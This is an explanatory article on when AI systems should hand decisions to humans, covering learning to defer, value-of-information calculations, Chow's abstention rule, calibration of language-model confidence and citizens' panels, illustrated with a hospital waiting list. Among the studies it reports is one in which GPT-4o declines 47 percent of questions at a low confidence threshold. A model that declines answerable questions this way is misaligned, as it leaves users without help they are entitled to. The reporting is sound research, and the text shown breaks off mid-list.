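# When an AI system should hand a decision to humans: learning to defer, the cost of asking, and collective bodies

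## What does it mean for an AI system to hand a decision to humans?

An AI system hands a decision to humans when it could produce an answer but leaves the decision to a person or a group. Designers build such systems for work in which mistakes can have serious consequences, such as medical diagnosis, lending or bail. The system decides the routine cases, and a component called the rejector selects the cases to hand over. The share of cases that the system decides itself is called its coverage. Research on rejectors goes back to the 1950s, and nearly all of it deals with one expert, or a handful, who can answer soon and whose answers someone can later mark right or wrong. More recently, researchers have proposed sending some decisions about AI, and some decisions that AI systems would otherwise make, to the public through bodies such as citizens' assemblies. It is unclear whether the older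 models still work for such bodies.

Handing a decision to humans is narrower than human oversight. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues separate the two in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a survey from March 2026. Under oversight, the machine answers every case and a human accepts or rejects each answer. In what they call learning to abstain, an algorithm assigns each case to either the machine or the human, and only the one assigned answers. This saves a lot of human work, but the human never sees the cases assigned to the machine and so cannot catch its errors.

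Suppose an AI system orders a hospital's waiting list for surgery. It estimates from each patient's record how likely the patient is to get worse while waiting, and combines that risk with pain and time already waited to assign a place in the queue. Two kinds of question can come up. The first is about a particular patient. For example, a man waiting for a heart valve has two test results that contradict each other, and a clinician who examines him could say which to believe. The second is about the rule itself, such as whether a patient in severe pain who joined the list last week should go before one in moderate pain who has waited a year. Examining the patients can't settle that, but the hospital could ask a citizens' panel, a group of residents who hear evidence, discuss it and recommend a priority rule for the system to apply to everyone.

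Most of the field's terms apply directly to the clinician's case. The system has good calibration if, among the patients it gives a 20 percent risk of getting worse, about 20 in 100 do. Whether a patient did get worse is the ground truth, a right answer that does not depend on anyone's opinion. The query cost is everything the hospital gives up by asking, including the clinician's paid time, the interrupted ward round and the delay. The hospital weighs this against the value of information, which is how much better it can expect its decision to be if it learns the answer first. If the man with the heart valve goes to the top of the list whichever test is right, asking about the tests has no value, however unsure the system is. Capacity is the number of cases the clinicians can settle in a given period, perhaps thirty a week. Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open, as when the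 hospital holds an operating slot provisionally until a new scan comes back.

### Three strands of research, three pictures of the human

The oldest research on this question dealt with machines that read print. Printed characters reach the machine smudged or distorted, and it is sometimes better for the machine to refuse to read a character than to misread it. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory. He gave a weight to each kind of outcome (an error, a refusal, a correct reading) and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss, or the lowest error rate for a given rate of refusals. Chow (1970) set out the best rule for refusing and how errors trade off against refusals. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, trace a family of methods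 back to this work. The most relevant here is selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains.

A character that the machine refuses to classify presumably goes to a clerk, but the calculation represents the clerk only as a fixed penalty for each refusal, or as a limit on how many refusals the designer will accept. A waiting-list system built this way would refer the patients it was least sure about to the clinician on duty, whether or not the clinician knew any more about them.

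Mixed-initiative interaction came out of a dispute in the 1990s between researchers who wanted programs that act on a user's behalf and researchers who wanted better tools for users to operate themselves. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz argued for combining the two, so that either the person or the system may act, ask or take over, depending on the expected benefit. His test case was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was intermediate, and opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment if it was high. If the user ignored the question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on the probability that the user wanted help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

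LookOut's user has limited attention, and Horvitz takes into account the burden of interrupting them needlessly. The user is also sitting at the screen and can reply in seconds. LookOut asks about the user's own wishes, and the user is the authority on those. In that respect, a citizens' panel choosing a priority rule looks more like LookOut's user than like a doctor reading a scan.

The third strand, learning to defer, takes the human's strengths and weaknesses into account. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that screens for melanoma, a skin cancer, and can pass a case to a doctor who has further tests available. The model does badly on melanomas without pigment, so a system that defers based only on the model's confidence will send those to the doctor. If the doctor does even worse on them, the model should keep them despite its low confidence. Similarly,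 if a judge is biased and errs badly about one group of defendants, a bail model may do better to decide its uncertain cases from that group itself. Learning to defer therefore trains the system to choose case by case between its own answer and the human's, based on how reliable each is on that kind of case. The paper shows that the older approach, which considers only the model's confidence, is the special case where the human is equally reliable on every case.

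This much richer account requires a record of human decisions alongside the true outcomes. Such records are hard to find, so Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers. They also treat the human as a fixed black box that the designer can't retrain or inspect. As Ruggieri and Pugnana describe the general problem, the human's answers are typically available for only a small sample of cases, the share of cases that go to the human is limited, and asking can carry a penalty even when the answer is correct. Punzi and colleagues model the human the same way as the machine, as a predictor whose output may or may not match the true label, which is a reasonable description of a dermatologist.

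### The bodies that might receive the question

A collective body is a group that decides by a set procedure. Its decision, the collective verdict, may differ from what most of its members thought before they met. A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lot to learn about a question, discuss it and recommend an answer. Citizens' assemblies and the hospital's panel are mini-publics. A deliberative poll also brings a sample of the public together, but it measures opinions before and after the discussion instead of asking for an agreed text. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* that a large shift in opinion is a sign that the public was poorly informed to begin with. A standing board has a continuing membership and takes cases as they arrive. A legislature is also a standing body, but its members are elected and can rewrite the question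 before they answer it. A referendum puts one fixed question to the whole electorate.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes mini-public processes in terms that fit a query from a machine well. The process takes a remit, which states what needs deciding, and a constituent population, the people in whose name the body decides, and it produces a decision. For the waiting list, the remit might be how to weigh severity against time waited, and the constituent population might be the residents the hospital serves. Someone has to write the remit and draw a sample of the population before anyone answers, and an outside organisation with experience of such processes often runs the whole exercise.

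In-person deliberation often has room for only 100 to 200 participants, and an assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Nobody would spend that on a single case like the man with the heart valve, but it may be quite reasonable for a rule that covers many patients. If a panel costs $300,000, for example, and its rule sets the order for 20,000 patients before the hospital revisits it, the cost is $15 a patient, which could well be less than one consultation with a clinician. Delay can't be spread across patients in the same way, because the list still needs some order while the panel deliberates. The cost and the delay make it tempting to use a proxy, a cheaper source such as a poll, a smaller panel or a simulation with a language model, to estimate what the full body would have decided.

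### Why anyone would send an AI system's decisions to the public

Ovadya and colleagues make the most developed proposal. They see a stronger moral case for giving up control over a decision when it affects third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify a democratic process. Most of their examples are decisions by regulators and AI companies, such as which safety thresholds a model must meet before release, but some are decisions by AI systems themselves, including systems that play a significant role in running utility-scale infrastructure. Decisions about a hospital waiting list arguably meet all three conditions, since patients bear the consequences and few can go elsewhere.

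The Democracy Levels framework, inspired by the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars, grades how much power a single authority has passed to a democratic process. Here are the levels, with a hypothetical version for the hospital.

| Level | Role of the democratic process | On the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None; the authority decides alone | Managers write the priority rule |
| L1 | Informs the authority | A panel makes recommendations, and managers use them as they see fit |
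| L2 | Specifies a full decision, which stands unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a process or criteria fixed in advance | The panel writes the rule, and managers can veto it on grounds they published beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision, within its remit and if feasible | Managers must apply the panel's rule |
| L4 | Starts automatically under a stated condition, and binds | A new panel convenes whenever the typical wait passes a year |
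| L5 | Also governs when and how such processes run | A set of public bodies decides when to convene panels and with what powers |

At L4, a condition automatically sends a question to humans, so it works like a rejector in machine learning. The framework does not specify how to set that condition, but it includes a questionnaire for choosing a level. Uncertainty and a need for diverse perspectives count in favour of a higher level, while complex interdependencies and emergencies count against it.

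Existing practice is mostly low on this scale. Anthropic arguably reached L1 when it gathered principles for a language model from a roughly representative group of Americans. Meta's Oversight Board, a standing board that reviews content moderation, reaches L4 on individual posts, but its broader policy opinions are only advisory and so count as L1. (It was also not designed to be representative.) For the waiting list, one would want nearly the reverse, with the public body having authority over the general rule and clinicians deciding single cases. Ovadya and colleagues draw a similar line. They agree with the objection that non-experts should not decide technical matters, but reply that many choices about AI, including what goal to give a system, depend on values.

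Their paper is a position paper, so it offers arguments and a checklist but does not test whether decisions improve as the level rises. They warn that moving to a higher level with a poor process can bind an authority to a bad decision.

Konya and colleagues sketch an ideal institution in which a small executive body makes decisions that are urgent or need knowledge the public lacks, and citizens decide important matters that can wait. An AI system that acts all day cannot convene citizens for each decision, so Konya and colleagues propose tracking the public's wishes continuously and asking most about the decisions for which existing information about those wishes is poor. This is close to a mixed-initiative system in which the user is a whole population.

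### What changes when the expert is a citizens' panel

The panel does not fit the role these models give the human, partly because it is not a single expert. Its members disagree, its procedure turns their disagreement into a verdict, and a different draw of residents might have reached a different verdict. It also has no track record. A system can learn how far to trust a clinician from hundreds of earlier cases, but a panel that meets once gives only one verdict, on a question that may never recur in the same form.

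A program like LookOut can pause for an answer because almost nothing happens in the meantime. A panel needs weeks or months, during which patients join the list, have their operations or deteriorate, and the system has to keep ordering them by a provisional rule. The query cost then includes any harm that rule does, as well as the panel's fee. Thirty patients a week can compete for the clinicians' attention, but the panel may have time for only one question, so somebody has to choose a question worth asking and word it so that the answer covers thousands of cases nobody has seen yet.

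The hardest assumption to carry over is that there is a ground truth to learn from. If the clinician judges that the man with the heart valve can wait, and he collapses in the second month, the hospital has evidence against that judgment and can use it to train the rejector. If the panel puts long waits ahead of severe pain, the hospital may later find that the rule has side effects the panel did not expect, such as more emergency admissions. But the hospital asked the panel how much pain a year of waiting ought to outweigh, and later events cannot show that.

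## When is a question worth its cost?

A system should ask a question if it can expect the answer to improve its decision by more than the question costs. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) and *Information Value Theory* (Howard, 1966) set out how to calculate that improvement. Designers of language-model agents still use this calculation to decide when an agent should ask its user a question.

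The man waiting for a heart valve has two tests that contradict each other. Suppose the hospital can leave him at his place in the queue (option A) or move him to the top (option B). The system is 80 percent sure that A is right, and a mistake in either direction does 100 units of harm. If the system acts alone, it picks A and is wrong in one case out of five, which does 20 units of harm on average.

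### What an answer is worth

Howard imagined a clairvoyant who always answers correctly. If the system could ask the clairvoyant, it would never choose wrongly, so its expected loss would fall from 20 to 0. The expected value of perfect information is therefore 20. Van Dorp and Mazzuchi (2006) point out in their lecture notes, *Value of Information*, that the clairvoyant must name each outcome exactly as often as it occurs. So in 80 percent of cases the clairvoyant would only confirm the system's choice, and all of the value comes from the other 20 percent.

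Clinicians make mistakes. If 80 of 100 patients like this one should stay where they are and 20 should move up, a clinician who is right 95 percent of the time about each group will say "move up" for 19 of the 20 and, mistakenly, for 4 of the 80. Because 19 of those 23 patients should move up, the system is better off following the advice. It then gets 5 patients wrong instead of 20, its expected loss is 5, and the answer is worth 15.

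A clinician who is right 75 percent of the time says "move up" for 15 of the 20 patients who should move up, but also for 20 of the 80 who should stay put. Most of the 35 patients who get that answer should stay put, so the system should choose A even after hearing "move up". Asking this clinician is therefore worth nothing, because the answer never changes the system's choice.

| How often the clinician is right | System's choice after "move up" | Expected loss | Value of the answer |
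|---|---|---|---|
| Always | B | 0 | 20 |
| 95% | B | 5 | 15 |
| 85% | B | 15 | 5 |
| 75% | A | 20 | 0 |

If an examination costs the equivalent of 6, the hospital should ask the 95 percent clinician but not the 85 percent one, even though both are more reliable than the system.

The general rule, in the notation of Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, starts from b(θ), the probability that the system assigns to each possible state of the world θ, and U(θ, a), the utility of taking action a in that state. Acting now is worth the expected utility of the best available action:

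V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

A question q has several possible answers y, each with a probability p(y), and each answer would change the system's beliefs from b to some new set b_y. The value of the question is the average worth of acting after the answer, minus the worth of acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The system asks a question q only if its value of information, VoI(q), is greater than the query cost c. If several questions meet this condition, the system asks the one with the largest difference between VoI(q) and c, updates its beliefs and recalculates. Perfect information is the special case in which every answer leaves only one possible state.

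The value of perfect information is an upper limit on what any real answer can be worth, so it is useful even when nobody knows how reliable the answerer is. The citizens' panel costs $300,000 and sets a rule for 20,000 patients. If the managers see a 20 percent chance that the panel would reject their provisional rule, and they put the harm of applying a rejected rule at $50 a patient, knowing the verdict is worth at most $200,000 (0.2 × $50 × 20,000). They should not convene the panel for its answer alone. At $100 a patient the limit is $400,000, and the panel might be worth convening.

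### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz applied this reasoning to LookOut, the scheduling program, which could act, ask or leave the user alone. He gave a utility between 0 and 1 to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acts and whether the user wanted it to. Suppose opening the calendar scores 1 if the user wants it opened and 0 if not. Doing nothing scores 1 if the user doesn't want it opened and 0.4 if they do, since they can still click an icon. If p is the probability that the user wants the calendar opened, acting has an expected utility of p and doing nothing has 1 − 0.6p. The two are equal at p = 0.625, so the program should act when p is above this threshold and do nothing when it is below.

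Suppose the program can also ask the user. Users know whether they want a meeting, so in the simplest case the answer always leads to the right action and the only loss is the annoyance of the question. If that annoyance lowers the score by 0.2, asking scores 0.8 whatever p is. There are now two thresholds instead of one, and the program should do nothing when p is below 0.33, ask when p is between 0.33 and 0.8, and act when p is higher.

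Both thresholds depend on what the user is doing. If the cost of asking is 0.3 because the user is deep in other work, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.7. If the cost exceeds 0.375, the program should never ask. Horvitz notes that unwanted action also does more harm when the user is concentrating, which raises the threshold for acting. Inaction does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers that threshold. LookOut let people enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Setting the thresholds still involves an implicit judgment about utilities.

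In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, the cost of interrupting is mostly a number that somebody supplies. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) tried to estimate it. Its model uses the user's calendar, the sound in the room, and mouse and keyboard activity to infer the probability that the user is in each of several states, such as writing, browsing or being in a meeting. Each state has its own cost of interruption, and the expected cost is the average of these costs, weighted by the probability of each state. This is compared with what the user would lose by reading the message later, when they next check their email unprompted.

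Suppose a message loses 2 units of value a minute and the user will probably look in ten minutes, so an immediate alert is worth 20. If an interruption costs 50 in a meeting and 5 otherwise, and there is a 60 percent chance that the user is in a meeting, the expected cost is 32. That is more than the alert is worth, so the program should hold it. Horvitz and colleagues also show that several messages together can justify an interruption even if none of them would alone, because the user is distracted roughly once. A hospital could similarly save up its questions for a clinician and ask them together.

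A single assumed cost of asking is unlikely to suit everyone. In a study by Rosenthal and colleagues, described in the survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), some phone users had no problem with interruptions at work and others found them very disruptive. One number per question may not be enough either. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents sharing one human, and assigns separate costs to notifying the person, the time they spend answering and the delay.

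### Language models that estimate the value of their own questions

LookOut had to infer only one goal and offered only one service. A language-model agent may receive almost any request, so nobody can specify its probabilities and utilities in advance. The recent approach is for the model to estimate them during the conversation.

Dong and colleagues prompt a model to give a probability for each thing the user might mean. The model then simulates the possible replies to a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question and revises its probabilities after each. One of their tests is a version of 20 questions. The agent either identifies an animal, for 1 point, or diagnoses one of 15 diseases from a real patient's chat with a doctor, for 10 points. The penalty for asking a question is the same in both, so the agent has reason to ask more before it makes a diagnosis.

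Dong and colleagues compared the value-of-information agent with simpler policies, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's stated confidence passes a set level. The best confidence level changed with the cost of a question, so a designer would have to retune it for every setting. The value-of-information agent needed no tuning and matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions, but it did badly at higher costs. In the 20-questions game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it won by 5.01 to 3.65 when each question cost 0.05, but lost by 1.38 to 2.28 at a cost of 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0. If its estimates were accurate, it should do worse than never asking only by chance, because it asks only questions whose expected gain exceeds their cost. It was probably overestimating how much its questions would help.

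REVOIR, from Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, handles open-ended questions and answers. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. There are several versions of the film, so the request is ambiguous. In question answering, REVOIR proceeds as follows:

1. A language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user means (the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and so on) and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores become probabilities.
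2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve the user under each hypothesis. The weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. The model drafts five candidate questions. For each one it simulates the user's reply under each hypothesis, revises the probabilities, drafts a new answer and rates that.
4. REVOIR subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing the reply. It asks the best question if the result is higher than the value of acting now, and otherwise it answers.

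The designers set a message's cost by its length in words. The cost is zero up to a budget, then rises steadily to 1 (the value of a perfect answer) at twice the budget.

The value of acting can also include what the system learns from it. If the user can correct a wrong answer, answering can draw out information just as a question would. REVOIR also simulates these corrections, and it often finds that asking a clarifying question is no better than answering now and fixing the answer later. With a small Llama model and a budget of 400 words, it asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When users could correct the answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections. The other methods did not reduce their questions in this way. This approach depends on corrections being easy to make, so it does not help with actions such as surgery that can't readily be undone.

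Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on two benchmarks. One, CondAmbigQA, consists of 2,000 ambiguous questions, and a second language model scores the final answer from 0 to 1. The small Llama model scored 0.49 when it answered directly and 0.55 at best with REVOIR. It scored only 0.62 when it was given the correct answer to put into words, so questions had little room to help. A method that generated 20 attempts at each turn and took a vote scored slightly higher than REVOIR (0.56), but it used over three times as much computation. Letting a model reason for longer did not help it decide what to ask, and GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings.

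The results on ADAPT are much stronger. In this benchmark, an agent cooks in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The agent's score is the share of those preferences it satisfies.

| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
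| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Model that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

Other researchers trained Reflection-DPO specifically to ask clarifying questions in this benchmark. Without any training, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, compared with 43 to 44 percent for Reflection-DPO, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The penalty for each question was almost zero in this test (0.0005), so REVOIR stopped after two questions mainly because it estimated that a third would not improve the meal.

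The decision rule does not account for the whole gain. The best version also had example preferences from other users in its prompt and kept a separate probability for each preference. Versions that used the same rule but had no examples and weighed complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33 to 36 percent, about as many as a plain language model that asked a similar number of questions. The quality of the beliefs that go into the calculation seems to matter at least as much as the calculation.

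### Reducing uncertainty and improving the decision

Many systems choose the question expected to reduce their uncertainty the most, and stop once they are certain enough. This method, called maximising expected information gain, can recommend questions that are useless for the decision. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. Consulting the 75 percent clinician, for example, reduces the system's entropy about the patient by about a sixth on average, from 0.72 to 0.60 bits, but the system still chooses A whatever the clinician says.

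To measure the difference, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REIGN, a copy of REVOIR that scores certainty about what the user means instead of the quality of the answer. On CondAmbigQA with the small Llama model, REIGN's correctness stayed below 0.54 even with up to 9 questions, while REVOIR reached 0.55 with 5.6. REIGN keeps asking as long as it can narrow down the user's meaning, even if the answer would be the same. The gap in correctness is small, and REVOIR's main advantage is that it saves the user time.

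Nguyen-Hien and colleagues restate a classical result that free information should never make a decision worse on average, because a system can always ignore an answer and do what it would have done anyway. A system that cannot change its action, however, gains nothing from asking. The proof assumes that the system's probabilities are right and that it has the same options before and after the answer.

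### What the calculation needs, and how it goes wrong

The calculation depends on the system's probabilities, the stakes and a model of whoever answers. An error in any of them can make the system ask too often or too rarely, or follow advice it should have ignored.

Suppose the system assigns A a probability of 97 percent but is right only 80 percent of the time. By its own estimate it is more reliable than the clinician who is right 95 percent of the time, so it never consults him, and it loses 20 per patient when it could have lost 5. Underconfidence can also increase the loss. If the system instead assigns A only 60 percent, it will consult the clinician who is right 75 percent of the time and follow his answer, which raises its loss from 20 to 25, not counting the cost of the examination. The proof that information cannot hurt does not apply here, because the system's probabilities are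 wrong. Dong and colleagues found that their models were reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing diseases, where a right answer was worth ten times as much.

Higher stakes can make the same clinician's answer useful. Suppose the loss from leaving a patient in place who should have moved up is 300, while the loss from the opposite mistake is still 100. Without asking, the system still prefers A, with an expected loss of 60. But when the 75 percent clinician says "move up", the system should now follow the advice. Asking therefore lowers the expected loss to 35, so the answer, previously worth nothing, is now worth 25.

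REVOIR had a similar result on CondAmbigQA. When allowed to reason, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat every interactive method by answering directly, without asking any questions. When asked about Santa, it named the actors from five film and television versions. The scoring did not penalise length, so covering every possibility was the best strategy. A user might have preferred one short question to reading the whole answer.

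The model of the answerer is probably the hardest of these to check. If the hospital believes that a clinician is right 95 percent of the time and the true figure is 75, it expects to gain 15 from each answer but loses 5. REVOIR predicts its user's replies with a language model, and the users in its tests were also language models, though with a different model and prompt. REVOIR still performed well when the simulated user was inattentive and one reply in five was something like "Just go with your best guess". That is a fairly easy test, since such replies are easy to recognise, and a user who gives a confident wrong answer would be more dangerous. Nine people also reread some of the conversations. They agreed with 64 of the simulated user's 71 acceptances, but would have been satisfied with 10 of the 18 answers it rejected.

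Both REVOIR and the agent built by Dong and colleagues look only one question ahead, which can undervalue asking. Suppose the stakes are equal again and the hospital has two clinicians who are each right 75 percent of the time and make mistakes independently. Neither is worth consulting alone. If both say "move up", though, there is a 69 percent chance that the patient needs to be moved up, and the system should move him. Consulting both is worth 6.25, but a system that values one question at a time would never consult the first clinician.

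The way a system asks can also change how good the answer is. A clinician who sees the system's opinion along with the question may order fewer tests before replying. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a person who receives advice and then decides how much more information to pay for. The advice never makes the final decision worse on average if there are only two possible states of the world, but it can if there are three. In their example, a treatment helps severe cases a lot, helps mild cases a little and harms patients with a third condition. The advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip tests that were worth doing. The clinician's record from before the system was introduced would then overstate the value of the answer.

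## When should a model decline to answer?

In selective prediction, a system decides whether to answer using only the penalty for declining and its probability of being wrong. It doesn't need a model of the person who answers when it declines.

### Chow's rule

Chow found the best rule for a machine that can refuse to read a character, and the same rule works for any model that chooses among a set of categories. Let a right answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1 and an abstention c. If the model gives its most likely category a probability of p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, because that is how often the answer will be wrong. Abstaining always costs c. The model should therefore abstain when 1 − p is greater than c, which is the same as

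p < 1 − c

Suppose the hospital's system sorts new patients into urgent, soon and routine, and the managers set c at 0.1, meaning they would refer ten patients to a clinician to avoid one error. The threshold is then 0.9. If the system is 93 percent sure that a patient is routine, the expected loss from answering is 0.07, which is below c, so it should answer. If it is 85 percent sure, the expected loss is 0.15, so it should refer the patient.

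The system doesn't need the exact probability, since 0.93 and 0.99 lead to the same decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) therefore avoids estimating probabilities, which deep networks often get wrong. With two categories and c = 0.1, the method would train one classifier to answer "urgent" only when the probability of urgency is above 0.9, and another to answer "urgent" whenever it is above 0.1. The system abstains if the two classifiers disagree.

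When some mistakes are worse than others, the model should compare c with the expected loss of its best answer. Suppose missing an urgent patient has a loss of 3 instead of 1. If a patient has a 5 percent chance of being urgent, treating them as non-urgent has an expected loss of 0.15. If c is lower than that, the model should refer the patient, even though it is 95 percent sure the patient is not urgent.

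### Trading coverage for accuracy

Managers may find it hard to choose a value for c, because they must weigh clinicians' time against harm to patients. They may find it easier to set a limit on errors or on referrals. Selective risk is the average loss on the cases the system decides itself. If all mistakes are equally bad, it is the error rate on those cases.

Imagine 1,000 patients and a well-calibrated system. It is 98 percent sure about 500 of them, 92 percent sure about 250, 80 percent sure about 150 and 60 percent sure about 100. Raising the threshold has these effects:

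| Answer only above | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Total cost if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 60 | 6.7% | 70 |
| 0.9 | 75% | 30 | 4% | 55 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 10 | 2% | 60 |

Chow's threshold of 0.9 gives the lowest total cost. It limits the risk of error for each accepted patient to 10 percent, and most accepted patients are safer than that, so the selective risk is only 4 percent.

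The problem can be set up by fixing the cost of abstaining, the highest acceptable selective risk, or the lowest acceptable coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three lead to the same strategy, which is to answer the cases whose expected loss is below some threshold. A hospital whose clinicians can take 250 of these patients ends up with the same policy as one that sets the cost of abstaining, c, at 0.1.

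The system may have to choose at random among cases exactly at the threshold. If the managers allow a selective risk of 5 percent, the system can answer for a randomly chosen third of the patients it is 80 percent sure about. It then makes 40 errors in 800 answers. When confidence varies smoothly from patient to patient, hardly anyone falls exactly on the threshold, so random selection isn't needed.

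### Why calibration matters

If the system is right about only 80 percent of the patients to whom it assigns 92 percent confidence, it makes 60 errors at the 0.9 threshold instead of 30. The total cost rises from 55 to 85, and the hospital would have done better to refer that whole group.

How much this matters depends on how the hospital sets the threshold. If the hospital refers a fixed number of patients, the system only has to rank them correctly, so a system that overstates its confidence by the same amount for every patient still refers the right ones. If the hospital fixes c instead, the same system refers too few patients.

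Overconfidence about one category can also upset the ranking. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each category. Others train a separate rejector alongside the model. According to Mao's *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued for this in 2016 because a confidence threshold is generally not optimal unless the model already makes the best possible predictions.

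### Getting a confidence estimate from a language model

An ordinary classifier produces a probability for each category, but a language model produces text, so designers often ask it to state how confident it is. They can also ask it the same question many times and measure how often the most common answer comes up.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers can be a poor guide to whether they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course who asked each question 50 times. The full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time on 77 percent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. For 48 percent of those questions, that answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate.

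Asking a model the same question again helps when its errors are random, but a model with a misconception will probably repeat it. Part of the agreement between answers also arose because the model tended to choose options in certain positions. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, but a smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found the same overconfidence in the most capable one.

Stated confidence did better than agreement with further answers in a small test by Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked two models 100 trivia questions. A randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95 percent of the time, and higher agreement with three further answers about 78 percent of the time. However, the models made only 17 errors between them, and rewording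 the request for confidence moved 4 to 9 percent of answers across a threshold of 0.8. Ding found no clear winner between the two methods on 50 harder questions from GPQA.

A model can rank its answers well and still be far too confident in all of them. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of small models, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy. Before applying Chow's rule, a hospital would have to correct such a model's stated confidence against known outcomes.

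### Letting the model apply the rule itself

One approach is to tell a language model the penalty for an error and let it decide whether to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* by giving models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The best policy is to answer only when confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 0.9, the same as Chow's rule with c = 0.1.

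The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 and they should have answered only if they were 99 percent sure. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini, for example, went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores were still below zero, so the models would have scored higher by declining every question. Their stated confidence was too high for the threshold to prevent enough errors. GPT-4.1-mini was 91 percent confident on average, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 points. All ten models are from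 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Giving a model a confidence threshold instead of a penalty can make it decline too often. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that GPT-4o declined 47 percent of questions at a threshold of only 10 percent. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model that was 80 percent confident abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46 percent.

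For now, it seems safer to take the confidence estimate from the model and apply the threshold in separate code. Training might eventually do better. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also describes models that outperform an external threshold at high penalties, but each was trained for a single penalty.

### When the cases change

A confidence threshold that works on one set of data may fail when the data change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images, adding disturbances such as cloud and motion blur. On clean images, the models tended to be more accurate when they were more confident. As the disturbances got worse, the benefit of abstaining on the least confident 10 percent of images fell to zero. For the most overconfident models it became negative, meaning that abstaining removed more correct answers than choosing images at random would have.

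Calibration may still work when the change is smaller, such as a change of language. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models on some languages and tested them on others. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 with the paper's method and 0.14 with the models' raw word probabilities.

A model can also decline cases that don't resemble its training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana call this novelty rejection, as opposed to ambiguity rejection, where the case is familiar but falls between two categories. They cite a medical system that declines to make predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. Under Chow's rule, the system would decline these cases only if its confidence happened to be low.

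### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, use it to decide when to hand over a case. For the hospital, a simple version would work like this:

1. Set aside some patients whose right category is known and whom the model did not see in training, say 99 of them.
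2. Score each patient by how unlikely the right category looked to the model. If the model gave it a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.2.
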